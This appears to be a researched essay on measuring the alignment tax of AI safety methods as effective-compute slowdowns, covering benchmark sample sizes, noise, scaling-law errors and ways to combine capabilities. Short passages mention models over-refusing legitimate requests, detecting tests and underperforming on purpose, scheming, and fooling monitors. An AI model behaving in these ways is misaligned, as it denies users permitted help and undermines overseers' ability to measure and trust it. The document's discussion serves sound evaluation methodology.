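A developer can calculate before the experiment how many questions it needs. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For two models with nearly equal scores, Miller's formula then becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*) / *δ*²

where *δ* is the difference to be detected, as a fraction. With a slope of 10, a slowdown of 1.1 lowers the score by only 0.41 points. The table assumes that slope, scores near 70% and one answer per question.

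| True slowdown | Drop in points | Separate questions for each model | Same questions, *ρ* = 0.5 | Same questions, *ρ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.41 | 192,000 | 96,000 | 38,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.79 | 53,000 | 26,000 | 10,500 |
| 1.5 | 1.76 | 10,600 | 5,300 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3.01 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 730 |

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions and MATH has 5,000, so neither has enough to reliably distinguish a slowdown of 1.1 from no slowdown under these assumptions. The number of questions needed falls with the square of the curve's slope. With a slope of 20 and a correlation of 0.8, about 9,600 questions would be enough.

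Kotawala warns against estimating how many questions a paired comparison needs by starting from the variance of one model's score and multiplying the resulting number of questions by 1 − *ρ*. This shortcut gives only about half the number needed, because the calculation should start from the variance of the difference between two models' scores.

### What "no significant degradation" allows

Papers on safety methods often report that a capability score did not fall significantly. This means the interval for the difference includes zero, but it may also include large losses. With 1,000 separate questions per model, even a drop of 3.9 points would not be significant. If scores rise 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the best estimate of the slowdown from that drop would be a factor of 2.5, and the interval would extend to 6.2.

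The uncertainty is even greater on small benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the seven-point fall after SafeChain training, which implied a slowdown of 1.7–1.8, is close to the smallest statistically significant drop.

For 40 comparisons between five open models on four benchmarks, Kotawala checked whether the benchmark was large enough to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% probability. The benchmark was too small in eleven comparisons, including all seven with gaps of two points or less. It was large enough for every gap above five points. Many alignment taxes are in the range where the benchmarks were too small.

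A developer who wants to claim that a tax is small should therefore report the upper end of the interval. If the largest acceptable slowdown is 1.1, the claim holds only if the upper end is below 1.1. When the true tax is zero, the developer needs 38,000 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the slowdown is below 1.1, the same number as for detecting a slowdown of 1.1.

### Noise that more questions do not remove

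Scores also vary between training runs of the same recipe, because the initial parameters and the order of the data depend on a random seed. If this typically moves each score by half a point, the paired interval in the example widens from 0.8–1.9 to 0.75–2.1. Even with unlimited questions, the multiple would still be uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, and only more training runs can reduce this error.

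The choice of checkpoint, a saved version of the model from a particular point in training, has a similar effect. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. With a slope of 10, that range corresponds to a factor of 1.5 in compute. They also trained 20 models with different seeds or data orders, and found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these models. A developer who can't afford repeated runs can therefore use the last few checkpoints to judge how noisy each benchmark is.

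Averaging over checkpoints reduces the noise. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. In a paired comparison, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. When Wang averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors.

Prompt format and the rules for extracting answers add further error, which cancels out of the difference only if it moves both models' scores equally. Testing both models in several formats shows how much the multiple depends on the format.

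Selective reporting can make noise look like a tax. Suppose an intervention has no effect, and a researcher tests it on ten independent benchmarks with 1,000 questions each, a slope of 10 and a correlation of 0.8. On average, the worst result will be a drop of 1.4 points, which looks like a 1.4-fold slowdown, and the best will look like a gain of the same size. Correcting the significance threshold for ten tests raises the number of questions needed to detect a 1.1-fold slowdown on any one benchmark from 38,000 to about 65,000.

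Combining many benchmarks into an index reduces the noise but does not remove it. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 an ECI score of 152, with a confidence interval from 149 to 157. That interval is eight points wide, much larger than the two-point losses used as examples earlier. A baseline and an altered model that were tested on exactly the same benchmarks would share some of this error, so the difference between them would be more precise than either score.

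### Why loss is usually more precise

Heineman and colleagues also measured how well benchmarks separate models. They divided the spread of scores among models trained with similar compute by the noise between checkpoints. For models with 1 billion parameters, this signal-to-noise ratio was 27.9 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but only 1.2 on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and 2.0 on MBPP, a programming test. Models of that size solve few mathematics or programming problems, so their scores on these tests are weak evidence of which model is better.

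Replacing the usual score with the model's loss on the text of the correct answer raised the ratio sharply, to 7.0 on GSM8K and 41.8 on MBPP. Rankings of 150-million-parameter models on MBPP then matched those of 1-billion-parameter models for 95% of pairs, compared with 68% with the usual score.

Loss is more precise than a right-or-wrong score because it measures how close the model came. It also requires no randomly sampled answers, and held-out text supplies far more tokens than a benchmark has questions. Suppose the baseline has a reducible loss of 0.30 and an exponent of 0.15, as in earlier examples. A slowdown of 1.1 then raises loss by 0.0043. If the difference between the two models' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.5, a million independent tokens would give a standard error of 0.0005. Tokens from the same document are related, so suppose the true standard error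 is three times larger. The 95% interval for the slowdown is still 1.03–1.17, which excludes 1.

Random seeds affect loss too. A loss difference of 0.002 between two runs of the same recipe would look like a slowdown of about 1.05×. Even a precisely measured loss is useful only if it reflects the capability in question, and after post-training it often doesn't.

### Errors in the fitted curve

Converting loss into compute also requires an irreducible loss and an exponent, and the published values can be wrong even for a well-known scaling law. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original Chinchilla results from a published graph and fitted the law again. Their irreducible loss was 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, compared with 1.69 in the original. The original fitting software had stopped too early, which also made the confidence intervals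 implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the Chinchilla team probably had fewer than 500.

The correction changes the estimated size of an alignment tax. If an intervention raises loss from 2.00 to 2.02, the slowdown is 1.5 under the original law and 1.8 under the refitted one. Advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data is less sensitive to such errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested that advice under various changes to the analysis and found it robust.

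Extrapolation makes the multiple much more uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for all the curves that fit a set of training runs almost equally well. In a synthetic example, at 300 times the compute of the largest run, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75 between two curves within 1% of the best possible fit. On four real datasets, extrapolated equally far, estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146 among curves that fit at least as well as the one the standard method returned, partly because that method had not found the best fit.

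This error mainly affects recovery multiples, since a researcher can usually find a compute slowdown by interpolating between real baselines. It affects slowdowns too if a predicted baseline replaces a real one. When Krajewski and colleagues predicted benchmark scores for models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit, the average error was 2 points, and on GSM8K it was 5.6 points. If scores rise 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a 2-point error changes the multiple by a factor of 1.6, which is more than many of the taxes a developer would want to measure.

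Readers often can't check these errors themselves. Li and colleagues found that many scaling-law papers leave out details needed to repeat the fit. A paper that states a compute multiple should therefore also include the question-by-question scores or raw losses, along with the compute used for each baseline.

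## Which capabilities should count in the price

An intervention has a different effective-compute multiple for each capability, even when measured with unlimited test questions and repeated training runs. To report the alignment tax as a single number, someone has to decide which capabilities count and how to combine them.

### Seven ways to combine three slowdowns

Suppose an intervention has a compute slowdown of 1.0 on writing, 1.3 on programming and 5 on chemistry. The developer earns 60% of its revenue from writing, 35% from programming and 5% from chemistry. For each tenfold increase in compute, the baseline gains 12 points on the writing test, 20 on the programming test and 4 on the chemistry test. The altered model therefore loses nothing on writing, 2.3 points on programming and 2.8 on chemistry.

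| Method | Combined slowdown |
|---|---|
| Take the worst case | 5 |
| Average the slowdowns | 2.43 |
| Average their logarithms | 1.87 |
| Average the share of effective compute that remains | 1.52 |
| Average the scores, then convert | 1.38 |
| Fit a one-number index to the scores, then convert | 1.26 |
| Average the logarithms, weighted by revenue | 1.19 |

On a $100 million training run, these figures put the tax anywhere between $19 million and $400 million.

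The worst case measures how much compute the developer would need to leave no user worse off. Restoring chemistry performance would take about five times the compute, if the slowdown stays constant with scale. Because a single training run improves every capability at once, the added compute would also improve writing and programming.

Averaging slowdowns directly can give contradictory answers. If an intervention has a slowdown of 5 on one capability and 0.2 on another, the average is 2.6, which looks like a tax. Stated as compute-equivalent gains, the same results are 0.2 and 5, which also average 2.6 but look like an improvement. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 1 either way. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommends it for computer benchmarks when results are stated relative to a baseline.

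Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because computer buyers care about the total time needed to do their work. In one example with three processors, the one with the best geometric mean took the longest to finish the weighted workload. Smith proposed weighting each task by its share of the workload and adding up the actual running times before comparing them with a baseline.

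That remedy suits inference compute, where the costs of separate tasks add up. If 1.0, 1.3 and 5 were multiples of inference compute, and the three kinds of task used 60%, 35% and 5% of it, the developer's bill would rise by 30.5%. The remedy suits training compute less well, because the developer pays for one run however many capabilities the model has. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) recommends the geometric mean when equal percentage changes matter equally, and another mean when absolute amounts matter. For training slowdowns, averaging logarithms is the better default.

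Averaging the effective compute that remains (100%, 77% and 20% in the example) can hide a large loss in one capability. If a model lost one of ten capabilities completely and kept the other nine intact, this method would still give a slowdown of only 1.11.

Averaging scores before converting them has a less obvious flaw. The average score falls by 1.69 points, and the average of the three baseline curves rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the slowdown is 10^(1.69/12), or 1.38. In general, if *b*ᵢ is the slope of each test's curve and *s*ᵢ the slowdown on it,

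log *s* = Σ *b*ᵢ log *s*ᵢ / Σ *b*ᵢ

Each capability's weight is therefore the slope of its test, regardless of the capability's importance. If the programming and chemistry tests swapped slopes, the combined slowdown would rise to 2.5, even though the three separate slowdowns would not change. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a similar problem with ordinary benchmark averages, which give extra weight to tasks with more room for improvement and to skills that several tests cover. A one-number index fitted by least squares, with the tests' difficulties held fixed, weights each capability by the square of the slope, which lowers the result to 1.26.

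### Four views of what to price

One view is that the alignment tax should reflect the capabilities customers pay for, because customers can switch to a less aligned competitor, as Leike warned. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) describes a similar method for benchmarks in general, which combines results according to the preferences of the system's users.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, extends customer pricing with an economic model of an AI company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model measures extra safety research by the services customers give up, whether the compute comes from them directly or from capability research that would have improved their service later. Putting these two different losses in the same unit requires an estimate of how much customers value better models compared with more use of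 existing ones.

Revenue weights measure how much customers spend on each capability now, which is a poor guide to how many would leave. If every chemistry customer switched to a competitor, the developer would lose 5% of its revenue, or more if some of them also bought programming help. A revenue-weighted slowdown of 1.19 doesn't predict either loss. Revenue weights also leave out anything the developer doesn't sell, such as research it does for itself.

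A second view measures the tax on the work people need the system to do. For automated alignment research, for example, Leike would accept a tenfold or even hundredfold tax under some assumptions. If each new generation of AI needs its own alignment work, the tax on the next generation must not be much higher than on the current one, or the taxes compound. If the work is instead a one-time search for a lasting solution, all that matters is whether humanity can raise enough money in time to cover the total cost. If the search would cost $1 billion in compute without a tax and $50 billion is available, the project could afford a tenfold tax but not a hundredfold one.

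Delay still matters in both cases. Leike says that if alignment research can't keep up with AI capabilities, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which would be very hard to coordinate. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research, mainly because capabilities research has clearer feedback and relies more on engineering. Its author spent about a week on the forecast and warns that the model behind it is very uncertain. If the forecast is right, a large tax on research skill would be less tolerable than the budget suggests, though a large tax on writing advertisements would still be irrelevant to alignment research.

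Supporters of a single general index can answer that results cannot be compared when the weights are chosen for one company or project. An index lets a reader compare one developer's data filter with another's fine-tuning method. A fixed metric also leaves less room for argument. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make this point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* about the proposed limits on pretraining loss, which they consider harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

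But they also doubt that everyone would agree on what counts as gaming. A company might change its tokenizer or train for something other than predicting the next token, whether for an innocent reason or not. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also discusses Kaplan's concern that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning. An alignment tax measured by one index would create a similar incentive, since a developer could protect the capabilities in the index and neglect the rest. Adding more varied tests helps only partly. According to *Beyond Arrow* (2026), earlier work on combining benchmarks found a trade-off between diversity and stability: the more the tests' rankings differ, the more easily a small change in the set of tests reorders the models.

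The remaining option is to publish a separate multiple for each capability without combining them. *EvalSafetyGap* takes this approach to safety evaluation, keeping capability, resistance to attacks and openness about governance separate. It accepts that some targets need several numbers, and says that any weights should depend on the decision being made. In the worked example, separate multiples would show the chemistry loss that most of the averages hide.

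Smith heard the same argument about computers in 1988 and answered that "single numbers will be used for performance comparisons" anyway. A reader given twenty multiples and no guidance will probably average them or quote the most dramatic one. The best compromise is to publish the profile with a combined figure for a stated decision, and to include the weights so that anyone who disagrees can substitute their own.

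### Disputed losses

Lost ability in a dangerous subject is usually the purpose of the intervention, so it shouldn't count toward the alignment tax. If the chemistry in the example consisted only of making nerve agents, the developer would leave it out, and the average of the other two logarithms would give a slowdown of 1.14 instead of 1.87. This exclusion gives developers an incentive to move subjects from the retain domain to the forget domain. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, strict filtering caused a threefold slowdown on sciences close to biology. A developer could remove that slowdown from the tax by announcing afterwards that medicine and chemistry had been part of the target. Vetted researchers who need the dangerous subject are still affected by the loss, which the developer can report separately.

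Refusals of legitimate requests should count toward the alignment tax. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety measures that made some legitimate uses harder. He calls this a performance tax because the model did worse on those uses than it could have. Two competitors with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more widely used, though the products differed in other ways. Developers should report these refusals, like others, separately from the compute multiple. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise recommends separate columns for over-refusal and for usefulness on harmless tasks.

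Situational awareness is harder to classify. It is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, including whether someone is testing it. A developer worried about scheming may try to reduce it, for example by removing documents about AI testing from the training data. Counting the lost knowledge as a tax would penalise the intervention for working. But an agent also needs to know what tools it has and what it can't do, and a customer may want help designing tests for AI systems. Skill at deception is also useful for ordinary work, since a model that understands lies well can write a better crime novel or recognise a fraudulent email.

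A sensible rule is to count losses on ordinary tasks but not losses in the skill of deceiving overseers. A developer could then test whether the altered model still detects fraud as well as before, and report its ability to fool a monitor separately as a safety result. Young's example of persuasive and manipulative writing suggests that some skills are too closely related for this rule to separate. In those cases, the developer has to state the loss and justify it.

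Reducing situational awareness can also distort the measurement. *EvalSafetyGap* lists evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance among the ways a score can diverge from real ability. Suppose the baseline model detects tests and performs better on them than it does for customers, while the altered model performs the same in both settings. The altered model will score lower even if the two models work equally well for customers.

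A gain in one capability can offset a loss in another for a customer who benefits from both, but not for one who relies only on the capability that got worse. Suppose the example had a fourth capability, following instructions, with a gain as large as the 3,900-fold one that Davidson and colleagues estimated for InstructGPT. Averaging the logarithms would then give a combined slowdown of 0.20, as if the altered model had been trained with five times the compute. For chemists, the model would still perform as if it had been trained with a fifth of the compute.

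As with SAVeR², the right baseline includes the training a company would do anyway. A company that skipped safety work would still teach its model to follow instructions, so only what the safety work adds beyond that should reduce the tax.

### Definitions that survive an incentive to reclassify

A company could use any of these choices to make the tax look smaller when selling a safety method, or larger when resisting a safety requirement. Even the choice of mean can change the result. The Spanish textbook *Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos* (2025) compares two computers that are practically tied on the geometric mean. One is 6% better on the harmonic mean and the other is 5% better on the arithmetic mean, so each manufacturer could truthfully advertise its computer as better.

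Researchers who want to slow AI development face a similar problem. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (November 2026) tried to specify which uses of compute a limit on capabilities work should cover. They wanted a limit on those uses to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjusted or relabelled their work to avoid it. They also wanted a definition simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it.

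Classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all of these requirements, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, partly so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety. In doubtful cases, they would rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They don't try to judge whether each activity improves capabilities, because the boundaries are too fuzzy.

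Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, similarly count any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They name misclassification as one way a company could evade a limit on this compute without outright lying. Their safeguards include an outside auditor and published descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company classified as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how the company divides its compute and describes its plan to give outside evaluators access to check such figures.

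The rule of including doubtful cases doesn't carry over to alignment taxes, because it relies on knowing which error is worse. A regulator limiting capabilities work knows this, but overstating a tax can discourage a useful safety measure, and understating it can push customers towards a less safe competitor. Counting every lost ability would also assign a filter for dangerous knowledge the highest tax when it worked best. Random sampling carries over better, since an auditor could draw tasks from a large pool in proportion to how people use the model. This would leave the developer less room to pick tests that suit it.

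### What a list announced in advance would fix

A developer can also publish its list of tests before training the altered model. The list should include the weights, the averaging method, the boundary of the forget domain and the treatment of refusals. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers also state in advance what result they expect, what would count against it, which data they will exclude and how precise the measurement must be. The developer then can't drop a test because the result is embarrassing, or switch from averaging logarithms to averaging scores because 1.38 looks better than 1.87.

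Such a list doesn't show that the tests are the right ones. A developer could run private trials first and announce only the tests where the intervention did well, unless an outsider chose some of them. The developer could also train the altered model on material resembling the listed tests, which would restore the scores without restoring the broader ability. Keeping some tests secret until the model is finished makes this harder.

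A fixed list also goes out of date. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had largely stopped separating the best models. This was true of 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old, so choosing new tests offers limited protection. A developer therefore needs to announce its rule for replacing tests in advance too, and should run the old and new tests side by side on both the baseline and the altered model. Otherwise, the change of tests alone could make the reported tax fall from one year to the next.
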